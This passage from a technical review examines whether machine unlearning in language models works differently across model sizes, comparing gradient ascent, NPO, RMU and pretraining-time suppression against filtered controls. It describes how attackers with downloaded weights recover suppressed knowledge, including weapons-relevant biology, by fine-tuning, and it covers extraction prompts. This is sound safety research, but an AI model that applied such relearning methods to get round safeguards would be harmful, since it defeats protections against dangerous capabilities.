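| RMU | 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.62 |

The 8-billion-parameter model usually scores highest on the facts it was supposed to forget, but it was also the only model that had properly learned the material. After the same fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 0.13 on the retained facts and the largest scored 0.99. Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the two smaller models' results on the rare facts are hard to interpret because those models knew so few of them.

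For the popular facts, dividing the score after unlearning by the original score roughly corrects for how much each model knew at the start. Gradient ascent left 22% of the original score in the smallest model, 11% in the middle one and 19% in the largest. For NPO, the figures were 28%, 66% and 41%. Gradient difference and RMU both left the largest share in the largest model and the smallest share in the middle one. None of the four methods shows a steady trend with size.

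Unlearning can fail because the update is too weak or because it does too much damage, and calling both cases "harder to unlearn" hides the difference. Gradient difference failed to make the largest model forget the popular facts, and the model's scores hardly changed on either those or the retained facts. Gradient ascent made the same model forget most of the popular facts, but the model also lost 59% of its score on retained facts. NPO failed in both ways on the middle model, which kept 66% of the popular facts and lost 63% of its score on retained facts.

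Damage within the benchmark did not clearly depend on model size, but larger models lost less general knowledge. After gradient ascent on popular facts, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 4.9 points in the smallest model, 2.2 in the middle one and 1.1 in the largest. This fits the view that size mainly protects the abilities that unlearning is meant to preserve.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones and that this effect grows with model size. At 8 billion parameters, support for the first claim depends on the method. Gradient ascent and NPO both lowered scores on popular facts further than on rare ones. But when gradient ascent removed popular facts, recall on retained facts fell by 0.72 points for every point forgotten, compared with 0.36 for rare facts. With NPO, the loss was about the same for both, at roughly 0.27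 and 0.26 points. The claim that the effect grows with size is hard to support because only the largest model had learned the rare facts.

Popularity is also confounded with where the model learned the facts. On the slightly larger 15% sets, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.54 on popular facts and 0.05 on rare ones before any fine-tuning. So it already knew about half of the popular facts but learned most of the rare ones during fine-tuning. We would expect facts learned during fine-tuning to be easier to unlearn even if popularity made no difference.

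The settings matter even more here than in the biography experiment. When Borisiuk and colleagues unlearned 15% of the facts from the largest model, choosing the rare ones, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.00001 left a score of 0.94 on those facts. Doubling the rate lowered that score to 0.02, but the score on retained facts also fell, from 0.99 to 0.04. The scores for all model sizes come from one learning rate and one random seed, so a slightly different rate could have changed how the models ranked.

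UNLamb's main limitation here is that it scores forgetting with the same questions that the unlearning targeted. It can show that a larger model has failed to forget a fact, but not whether the fact survives in a model that has stopped giving the answer.

### Leftover knowledge or a higher starting point

The same problem with starting knowledge affects the Qwen2.5 comparison by Zaradoukas and colleagues, in which larger models scored higher after unlearning. Their method, PURGE, has the model generate several answers to each question and rewards those that contain none of about 50 words and names associated with the target.

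The pattern held on fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts. But Zaradoukas and colleagues tested the models on famous people, and larger models probably knew more about them before unlearning.

PURGE also lowers scores only modestly, so the starting score is especially important. In the main experiment, on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, it lowered the score on direct questions from 0.523 to 0.422, leaving about 81% of the original. If it left 80% in every Qwen model, and the smallest started at 0.30 and the largest at 0.50, their scores afterwards would be 0.24 and 0.40. Unlearning would seem less effective in the larger model, even though both had lost the same share.

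Other research suggests that larger models probably know more before unlearning begins. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall across 16 models rose with model size and with the amount of published work on a topic. That evidence concerns scholarly references and is correlational, and newer models also tend to have better training data. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), larger models knew more of the facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times in training, but size made no consistent difference for facts that appeared more often.

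UNLamb seems to show the opposite. Before fine-tuning, recall of the popular facts rose from 0.10 to 0.54 between the smallest and largest Llama models, while recall of the rare ones never exceeded 0.05. Both results could be right if size matters most for moderately common facts, which appear often enough in training for a large model to learn them but not a small one. The popular facts in UNLamb may fall in this range, and the rare ones may be too obscure for even the largest model to learn. Comparisons of scores after unlearning would then be most misleading for moderately common facts.

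PURGE seems to leave knowledge behind, whether or not the amount depends on model size. When asked which pen name the writer of *The Stand* sometimes used, the unlearned Phi-3-Mini replied "Stephen King". This is wrong, but the model had evidently kept the link between the book and its author, which it was supposed to forget. When asked for Marie Osmond's debut single, it answered "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses". Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that their reward works on surface wording, and that they can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to retrieve.

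Researchers also sometimes say that larger unlearned models are more vulnerable to knowledge extraction. Ren and colleagues include this claim in their survey when discussing whether gradient ascent removes knowledge. It comes from To and Le (2025), who found in *Harry Potter is Still Here!* that larger unlearned models generally leaked more knowledge of Harry Potter than smaller ones.

This finding is weaker evidence than the survey suggests. Before unlearning, Harry Potter knowledge appeared in none of the answers from the smallest model in the comparison and in 69.7% of those from the largest. The smallest model may have leaked less because it contained less of this knowledge to begin with. To and Le also compared leakage for only two unlearning methods, one that trains the model on generic answers and one that subtracts a weight change associated with the unwanted text. Neither method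 is gradient ascent or NPO.

Some results show the opposite, with the smaller model keeping more of the targeted knowledge. Sun and colleagues applied gradient ascent to two LLaVA-1.5 models that had learned about invented people. The 7-billion-parameter model still answered 97.6% of the questions about the targeted people, compared with 54.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model also dropped to 66.5% on the people it was meant to remember. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, the larger of the same two models answered more questions after unlearning with NPO. The method and its settings can evidently reverse the effect of size.

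Sun and colleagues also tested their Qwen3-VL models with four kinds of question. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the 8-billion-parameter model revealed the least about the targeted people on all four, while the 4-billion-parameter model still scored 100% on one kind and 75.6% on another. The 8-billion-parameter model's result seems to contradict the biography experiment, but that model also retained the least about people who weren't targeted, so it may have revealed less because unlearning had damaged it more.

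### Why flat scores can hide a difference

The biography results are consistent with the flat forgetting scores that Di Gennaro and colleagues found across Qwen2.5 models. That study tested only the unlearned questions and reworded versions of them. In the biography experiment, larger models forgot at least as well as smaller ones when asked the kind of question used in unlearning. They kept more knowledge only when they had to complete a biography instead of answering a question.

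The linear layer from earlier sections shows how this could happen. In that layer, the score for another prompt about the same fact falls by $D\cos(x,x')$. Suppose $D$ is 5 in both a small and a large model. The cosines below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Cosine in small model | Fall in score | Cosine in large model | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unlearned question | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
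| A reworded question | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| A biography to complete | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A researcher who tested only the first two prompts would find no effect of size, but testing the biography would show that the large model had kept much more knowledge. The models differ only in that the large one represents questions and biographies more separately.

If this is what happens, the low overlap that protects a larger model's retained knowledge would also leave more of the targeted knowledge in place. Krishnan and colleagues didn't measure how similarly their models represented questions and biographies, so this is only a possible explanation. The two experiments also differ in that the GPT-2 models were much smaller and learned their facts during pretraining, while the Qwen models learned theirs through fine-tuning.

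This would be fairly easy to test on the Qwen models. Researchers could ask them to complete a passage about an author they had unlearned, or to judge whether a statement about that author is true, and compare the results with models of the same size that had never learned about the author. If the larger models were still no better than the smaller ones after this correction, the pattern in the biography experiment would probably be specific to very small models or to that experiment's settings.

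Changing the format may still miss knowledge that survives indirectly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model which no longer recalls a fact directly can often infer it from related facts. In the biography data, for example, one invented person worked at Microsoft, in Redmond. If a developer unlearns only the employer, a model that still remembers the city has a strong clue to the company.

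Benchmarks can unintentionally reward leaving such clues in place. UNLamb, for instance, counts it as a success when a model keeps other facts about the same subject. That is reasonable if the aim is to delete only one fact, but a method can then score well even if the model can still infer that fact from the others. Larger models may be better at such inference because they are generally better at reasoning. If so, a larger model could recover more of the forgotten facts than a smaller one, even if unlearning had left both with the same related knowledge.

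## Whether unlearned knowledge is cheaper to relearn in larger models

People who can download a model's weights can recover unlearned knowledge without a clever prompt by fine-tuning the model on text about the subject. If unlearning leaves more knowledge behind in larger models, they should need less of this text. But they would also need less if they learned everything faster than smaller models.

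A large model might relearn a subject quickly because it still holds some of the knowledge, or because it is easier to fine-tune in general. Both effects seem to be real. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers taught a language model the code numbers of medical terms, and the strongest predictor of fast learning was knowledge that the model already held but couldn't reliably produce. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune, in experiments that involved no unlearning.

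If a model relearns quickly because unlearning left some knowledge behind, a better method might fix the problem. But if the model is just a fast learner, no unlearning method will help much, because even a model that had never seen the material would pick it up quickly.

### A control at every size

To separate the two effects, researchers need a filtered reference model at each size they compare. Let $B_u(N)$ be the number of fine-tuning tokens that an unlearned model with $N$ parameters needs to regain the knowledge, and $B_f(N)$ the number that a filtered model of the same size needs to learn it. The useful quantity is the ratio

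$$R(N) = \frac{B_u(N)}{B_f(N)}$$

If $R$ is below 1, the unlearned model relearns the subject more easily than a model that never knew it, so its knowledge was only suppressed. An $R$ of 1 or more meets the definition of removal. Larger models are more prone to suppression only if $R$ falls as $N$ grows.

The invented numbers below show why $B_u$ isn't enough by itself. In both versions of the large model, relearning takes a fifth as many tokens as in the small model.

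| | Small model | Large model that learns everything faster | Large model that kept more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model needs | 10 million tokens | 2 million | 2 million |
| Filtered model needs | 50 million tokens | 10 million | 40 million |
| $R$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Lee et al. and Shilov et al. used filtered controls at only one model size per experiment, so their results can't show whether $R$ changes as models grow.

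Whether an unlearning method passes this test can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) applied this kind of control to image generators that had unlearned one class of picture. After a short round of relearning on handwritten digits, all the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained model did, but on photographs of faces they all produced more.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that relearning took longer when the fine-tuning that suppressed the knowledge had run for longer, so a fair comparison of sizes has to give each model a comparable amount of unlearning. The ratio is also only a proxy for leftover knowledge, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that relearning speed does not necessarily reflect how much information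 a developer removed.

### RMU against filtering, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

Two studies from 2026 include filtered models at several sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose to remove medicine because it is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and small models can learn some of it. They wanted to preserve biology, a closely related subject.

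At each size, one model was trained on all the text and others on filtered versions of it. Document filtering dropped every page that a classifier labelled as medical. Loss masking left medical tokens in place but didn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

Document filtering leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. About 77% of the pages contained medical tokens, but the classifier labelled only 18% of pages as medical, so most pages that mentioned medicine in passing stayed in. Document filtering therefore reduced performance on medical text less than token removal did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, while the token-removal model did only as well as one trained with about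 one seven-thousandth.

To test relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical articles, until it predicted medical text as well as the ordinary model of the same size. They tried several learning rates for each model and used the one that reached this level fastest. They compared the filtered models with models unlearned by RMU, which pushes activations on forget text towards a random direction.

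The compute needed for relearning, as a share of pretraining compute, fell with size for every type of model, but it fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, document-filtered models needed 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU models, models with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and models with token removal needed 13 times as many. The ratio $R$ above was therefore about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.08, respectively.

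This is the most direct evidence that larger models are more prone to suppression. The filtered models also learned faster as they grew, so general learning speed can account for part of the decline, but not for the greater decline in RMU models. The result also shows that a bad score is a poor predictor of how hard relearning will be. At the start of fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model, but most of that difference disappeared within a couple of steps.

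It is harder to say how far $R$ fell because of size. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings for every model: a learning rate of 0.0001, a random vector of length 20, a weight of 100 on the retain loss, and 1,000 training steps. The same settings can amount to a different intervention in a different model. If each entry of an activation vector has a typical size of 1, as in the earlier linear-layer example, the vector's length is about 21 in the smallest model and 45 in the largest. A target vector of length 20 would be about as long as a normal activation in the smallest model but less than half as long in the largest. (The true lengths may differ, since nothing forces the entries to have size 1.)

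The fixed number of steps raises a similar problem. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on correspondingly more text, but both were unlearned for 1,000 steps. Rathi and Radford ran RMU well past the point where the loss on medical text began to level off, so more steps might not have changed the score much, but they might still have made relearning slower, given the result in *Two Timescales of Forgetting*.

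$R$ also depends on the choice of filter. By the definition of removal used here, the right control is a model that never saw the target data, which favours token removal, the filter that gives an $R$ of 0.08. But Rathi and Radford suspect that filtering could eventually become less effective in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. $R$ would then rise even if unlearning had not improved, because the filtered models would be worse controls.

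### Three ways to count the cost

The decline in the share of pretraining compute looks dramatic, but most of it follows from the way compute grows with size. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token. If a model with $N$ parameters trains on $D$ tokens and later relearns a subject from $B$ tokens, the share is

$$\frac{6NB}{6ND} = \frac{B}{D}$$

A common rule for compute-efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the share $B/(20N)$. Even if models of every size needed the same amount of relearning text, the share would fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in model size. A falling share therefore doesn't show that large models relearn from less text, let alone that more knowledge remained. The comparison between RMU and filtering avoids this problem because $D$ is the same for both models and cancels out of $R$.

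The second study reports token counts, which make the difference easy to see. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also removed medical text, using a stricter document filter than Rathi and Radford's. The filter ranked pages by medical content and removed the top 20% of the corpus. At that cutoff, it caught 99% of the medical pages in a labelled test sample.

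They then applied RMU to the filtered models and fine-tuned them on PubMed until each one predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much training this relearning took after RMU, measured in three ways. The middle column is calculated from their token counts and the 20-to-1 rule.

| Model size | Tokens needed after RMU | Share of pretraining tokens | Multiple of filtering alone |
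|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.17 million | 0.0075% | 1.34 |
| 224 million | 0.17 million | 0.0038% | 1.43 |
| 521 million | 0.16 million | 0.0015% | 1.40 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | 1.47 |

As models grew, the training needed to undo RMU fell about tenfold as a share of pretraining. It hardly changed in tokens or relative to filtering, and relative to filtering it didn't fall at all, so only the first measure suggests that RMU becomes much easier to undo in larger models.

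Undoing RMU took about eight times as much total compute in the largest model as in the smallest, because each token takes about nine times as much. Relearning was therefore more expensive for an attacker who pays for computing time. The compute needed was still tiny, since 0.15 million tokens is about four steps of fine-tuning at 40,960 tokens per step.

Only the last column helps to separate leftover knowledge from general learning speed. The filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens at the smallest size and 0.10 million at the largest. As a share of pretraining, this was about a twelvefold drop, slightly more than RMU's, which is the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found. But the small rise in the ratio, from 1.34 to 1.47, is not good evidence of a trend, because the gap between RMU and filtering was about one training step at every size. Small differences in how quickly a model reached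 the relearning target could therefore change the ratio noticeably.

The number of tokens an attacker needs also depends on the optimiser, so counts from studies with different optimisers are hard to compare directly. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and attacked their main models with Muon, a newer optimiser. When they used AdamW for both stages, the filtered 113-million-parameter model needed 0.27 million tokens, about twice as many as with Muon.

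### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree on whether an RMU model is easier or harder to teach than a filtered one, mostly because they applied RMU to different models. Rathi and Radford don't name their model, but they contrast filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, which implies that they used the ordinary, unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi started from a model that had been trained without most of the medical text.

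Suppose it takes one step to undo RMU's scrambling and three steps for a filtered model to catch up on medical text. The costs would then be:

| Model | Steps to match the ordinary model | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary model after RMU | 1 | 0.33 |
| Filtered model after RMU | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1.33 |

RMU does the same thing in both cases, but it looks three times weaker than filtering in the first and a third stronger in the second. The ordinary model still has its medical knowledge, so retraining only has to undo the scrambling, whereas retraining the filtered model also has to teach it the medical knowledge it lacks.

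Glarou and Jaggi's RMU figures therefore measure how much harder RMU makes it for a model to learn medical knowledge. They can't measure how much knowledge unlearning leaves behind, because the models had little medical knowledge to begin with. RMU seems to add about one step, with no sign that this shrinks as models grow.

The different starting points may also explain the opposite trends. The example assumes that RMU never erases medical knowledge. If RMU erased some from small models but less from large ones, $R$ would fall with size in ordinary models. Filtered models would have nothing to erase at any size, so $R$ could stay flat. On this reading, both studies are right, and larger models are more prone to suppression.

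But differences in tuning could produce the same pattern. Glarou and Jaggi searched for good RMU settings at each model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the learning rate they chose fell from 0.001 to 0.00015, and the weight on the retain loss fell from 125 to 1. They also scaled the random vector to the length of each model's own activations, because a fixed length has different effects in different models. The fixed settings in the other study probably did not suit every size equally well.

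They also increased the amount of unlearning with model size. They ran RMU on medical text equal to about 2% of the number of pretraining tokens, or roughly 45 million tokens for the smallest model and 410 million for the largest. If Rathi and Radford had increased the length of unlearning in the same way, their largest RMU model might have been harder to reteach.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by applying RMU to ordinary models, tuning its settings at each size, and comparing the results with filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi already have the ordinary and filtered models, so most of the compute-intensive work is done. If $R$ still fell with size, the settings would be a much less likely explanation.

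### What the models had relearned

The endpoint in these experiments is also imperfect, because predicting medical articles well does not necessarily show that a model has learned medicine. A model can improve its predictions partly by learning the vocabulary and style of journal articles, and even the ordinary models, which had trained on web pages, probably still had some of this to learn.

Glarou and Jaggi measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss was 1.37 higher than the ordinary model's before fine-tuning. After about three steps, it matched the ordinary model's loss on PubMed without getting better at the questions, where its loss was now 1.54 higher. The RMU model's excess loss on the questions fell from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the filtered model's, so fine-tuning had undone the scrambling without teaching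 the model the missing medical knowledge.

This makes filtered models look easier to teach than they are, since $B_f$ includes little of the training needed to learn the subject itself. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of text and a similar stopping point, so their figures may have the same weakness. If both studies had trained models until they could answer medical questions, the filtered models would probably have needed far more text, but an ordinary model after RMU might not have, because it could recover answers it had already learned. The gap between suppression and removal may therefore be wider than we would infer from these budgets, though this isn't enough to determine whether it grows with model size.

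A study of a larger model supports this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons, and tested them with the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that kind of biology text. That is about 3,000 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed to reach its relearning threshold. Safeguards added after pretraining failed at least ten times sooner.

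So even a model with several billion parameters doesn't learn fast enough to erase the difference between filtered and suppressed knowledge. This tenfold gap and the six- to sevenfold gap that Shilov and colleagues found at 254 million parameters don't establish a trend with model size. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, and the two studies used different safeguards, subject matter and criteria for when knowledge had been relearned.

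### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's main result concerns a different kind of intervention, a method called DETER that uses gradient ascent during pretraining. The model trains on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the medical pages that the filter removed. This step uses five times the ordinary learning rate at that point in training. The method keeps separate running averages of the gradients for the two kinds of step, so that one doesn't distort the other.

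The resulting models were much harder to teach medicine than models simply trained without the medical text, and the difference grew quickly with model size.

| Model size | Tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens | Multiple of filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% | 13.53 |
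| 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 20.36 |

The three measures again give different results, but in the opposite direction. Resistance rose almost sevenfold when measured relative to filtering and about fivefold when measured in tokens, but it fell slightly as a share of pretraining, so the last measure alone would not show the increase.

Gradient ascent is a standard unlearning method, and here it became more durable as models grew. This may not contradict the view that larger models are more prone to suppression, because the durability seems to come from when gradient ascent is applied. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also applied it to the filtered model after training had finished, using the same medical pages and a penalty for drifting on other text. Relearning then took only about 1.05 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times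 for DETER.

The two versions did similar damage to general text prediction, but DETER did far more damage to medical text prediction. Gradient ascent on the finished model left its PubMed loss 0.47 above the ordinary model's, while DETER left it 11.10 above. One explanation is that the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps keep repairing the damage to other subjects, which lets the suppression go much further. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues found much harder to undo than RMU, also acts during pretraining.

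A high loss alone does not explain the durability. In a separate test at 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi let the two kinds of step share their running averages of the gradients. The final PubMed loss was 10.99 above the ordinary model's, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. Yet the two models were almost equally easy to teach, needing 1.62 and 1.66 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model. Nearly all the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

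They also varied when suppression began but kept the total number of ascent steps the same, so models that started later took these steps closer together. The table gives the amount of training needed to relearn the knowledge, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering.

| Model size | From the start | After 20% of pretraining | After 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
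| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | Not tested | 16.01 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size tested. The closer spacing doesn't explain this, because a 113-million-parameter model with the same close spacing from the start reached only 2.77.

Rathi and Radford found that delaying filtering until 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. Filtering can't undo earlier training on unfiltered data, whereas gradient ascent may work better once the model has formed a distinct representation of medicine to target.

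Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models form such representations earlier, which would let developers start suppression sooner without harming other subjects. This would fit the view that larger models are less entangled, and the biology results partly support it. Starting at 60% instead of at the beginning raised the loss on biology questions by 0.17, 0.23 and 0.32 in the three models, in order of size, so an early start protected biology more in larger models. But the resistance results showed no consistent trend with size. Starting at the beginning achieved 83% of the late-start resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi also didn't measure how the models represented the two subjects, or test different starting times at 1.03 billion parameters.

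The main comparison also used different settings for the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi reduced the learning rate for the ascent steps from five times the ordinary rate to three times, to keep general performance similar across sizes. This probably didn't create the upward trend, since weaker suppression would normally make a model easier to reteach, and resistance had already more than quadrupled between 113 and 521 million parameters. They also made the competing token filter stricter at this size, removing 20% of tokens instead of 15%. That may explain part of the rise in the token filter's resistance to relearning, from 1.50 to 2.16 times that of document filtering.

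A bigger concern is that they pretrained each model only once. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs, but these differed only in the order of the PubMed text. An unusual pretraining run could therefore account for some of the jump from 4.07 to 13.53. The models with a later start make this less likely, because they came from separate pretraining runs and their ratios rose similarly, from 3.67 to 6.78 to 16.01. But both series are divided by the amount of training needed to reteach the same filtered models, so an unusual filtered model would affect both.

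If the trend is real, suppression during pretraining can work better in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi tried several strengths of suppression in the late-start experiments, and larger models also gained more resistance for the same loss of general performance. But these results provide little evidence about unlearning, which has to remove knowledge from a finished model, because DETER mostly prevents the model from learning it. The filter had already kept most of the medical text out of training, and a multiple above 1 means that a model is harder to teach than one that never saw that text.

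Glarou and Jaggi came closest to testing DETER on a model that was also learning medicine in an experiment without the filter, where ordinary training steps taught medicine while the ascent steps worked against it. At 113 million parameters, suppression still made the model harder to reteach, but it did more damage to general performance for the same resistance. They suspect that this approach could work less well in larger models, which might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep their medical knowledge despite the suppression. They have not tested this in larger models.

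## How to compare unlearning across model sizes fairly

A small model and a large one may get the same test score after unlearning because unlearning worked equally well on both, or because one had learned less to begin with or received gentler updates. The examples below use invented numbers, except where they name a source.

### What each model knew beforehand

Larger models usually know more before unlearning. Dividing each model's score after unlearning by its score before adjusts for this, but the comparison can still mislead because the extra facts that a larger model knows are often the rarer ones, which may be easier to unlearn.

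Suppose unlearning leaves 50% of common facts and 10% of rare facts in place at every model size. A small model that knows 40 common facts and no rare ones keeps 20 facts, or 50%. A large model that knows the same 40 common facts and 40 rare ones keeps 24, or 30%. Unlearning looks less effective on the large model by the number of surviving facts but more effective by the percentage, even though the survival rate for each kind of fact is the same at every size.

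A fairer comparison uses the same facts, seen equally often by every model, which requires control over the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and planted book passages, synthetic biographies and test questions in the training text. They chose at random how often each item appeared, from 0 to 256 times. They also trained a matching version of each model without the planted text.

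Larger models memorise more from the same text, so equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal knowledge. Wei and colleagues confirmed this and found that models memorised a planted text less well when the rest of the training data grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. If a developer trains larger models on more text, these two effects work against each other.

### Learning rates and types of update

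Using the same learning rate for every model size can make a comparison misleading. Suppose the best rate for unlearning is 0.00003 in a small model and 0.00001 in a large one, and each model keeps 10 of 100 target facts at its best rate. If a researcher used only 0.00001, the small model would keep 50 facts, and the researcher would conclude that small models resist unlearning. If the researcher used only 0.00003, the large model would keep none of the facts but also lose most of its general ability, which would suggest that large models are fragile.

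Comparing unlearning methods at a shared learning rate can give opposite results depending on the rate. When Chew and colleagues unlearned real people and landmarks from a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU clearly beat a version of gradient ascent that penalises drift on retained data at a rate of 0.00001, but lost to it by a wide margin at 0.00005.

The same learning rate can also affect models very differently. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent for 100 successive deletion requests at a learning rate of 0.000003. Afterwards, accuracy on the forget data was 75.2% in Qwen3-14B, 16.8% in Yi-6B and 0.1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These models come from different families, so the differences don't measure the effect of size, but they could easily hide it.

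No simple formula gives the right learning rate for each model size. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives a rule in which the rate for full fine-tuning should be inversely proportional to network width, so a model four times as wide would need a quarter of the rate. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the best rate for full fine-tuning stayed near 0.00003. Their fitted trend for the Qwen3 models implies a fall of only about 30% when width quadruples, and they couldn't distinguish it from no fall. Both papers concern ordinary fine-tuning, so researchers still need to search for a good unlearning rate at each size.

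The best learning rate also depends on the type of update. Researchers often save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If a researcher fully fine-tuned a small model at 0.00003, then used LoRA at the same rate for a large model that didn't fit in memory, the large model would seem to resist unlearning only because its updates were far too weak.

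LoRA also changes a different share of the network at each size. For a square weight matrix of width $n$, an adapter of rank $r$ has $2rn$ trainable numbers, which is $2r/n$ of the $n^2$ in the original matrix. At rank 64, this share is 12.5% at width 1,024 and 3.1% at width 4,096. The smaller share may not matter much, since LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. But learning a task is different from erasing knowledge, so a size comparison should use either LoRA or full fine-tuning throughout, or test both at every size.

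### Where the knowledge came from

Fine-tuned knowledge seems easier to unlearn than pretrained knowledge, and larger models are likely to have learned more of any real-world test set in pretraining. Suppose a benchmark has 100 facts, of which a small model already knows 20 and a large one 60, and researchers fine-tune each model until it knows them all. If unlearning then removes 90% of fine-tuned facts and 40% of pretrained ones, the small model keeps 20 facts and the large one keeps 40, even though each kind of knowledge was equally easy to remove from both models.

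Using only invented facts avoids this problem but leaves pretrained knowledge untested, as *PULSE* (2025) points out about TOFU. The best method may also depend on the source of the knowledge. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods that edit individual facts seemed to work better on pretrained knowledge.

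The wording of the training text can also affect unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that a fact was much harder to unlearn when it shared a passage with facts the model was supposed to keep, and it recommends fine-tuning on several paraphrases of each fact to make later unlearning easier. A fair comparison would therefore use the same wording, in the same passages, to train models of every size.

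### Scores that reach their limit

Once a model answers every question correctly, accuracy can't show any further increase in its confidence. Suppose that on every question, a small model scores the correct answer 2 logits above the best alternative, and a large model scores it 8 logits above. Both have 100% accuracy. If unlearning reduces both margins by 3 logits, the small model will prefer a wrong answer every time and its accuracy will fall to zero, while the large model's accuracy will stay at 100%.

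Wei and colleagues' models did so well on some planted test questions that accuracy could hardly rise further. Loss was more informative because it also reflected how strongly a model favoured the correct answer. Strict measures can also miss differences when memorisation is weak. For Wikipedia passages planted four times, loss revealed significant memorisation in an 8-billion-parameter model, while a test of exact reproduction began to show it only at 16 repetitions.

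### Fast suppression and slow drift

The number of training steps is harder to correct for, because a model's outputs and internal representations can change at very different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, published in November 2026, shows this with an artificial grammar. Each symbol can expand into several equivalent pairs of lower-level symbols, and four levels of expansion produce a sequence of tokens. The researchers pretrained a 12.6-million-parameter model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the expansion rules.

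The model soon stopped generating the deleted rules. But when these rules appeared in a prompt, it still treated them as equivalent to the rules it had kept and used them to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

The researchers explain the gap by the way their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the updates to a weight keep pointing in the same direction, it moves by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point up and down at random, it moves by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to

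$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ \text{for a consistent push}, \qquad \frac{1}{\eta^2}\ \text{for random drift}$$

When they varied the learning rate, the suppression of outputs followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second. They then changed the training loss to ignore tokens that were already unlikely enough, similarly to NPO. This stopped further suppression of the deleted rules, but the model's representations drifted on the same schedule as before. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the drift without slowing the suppression.

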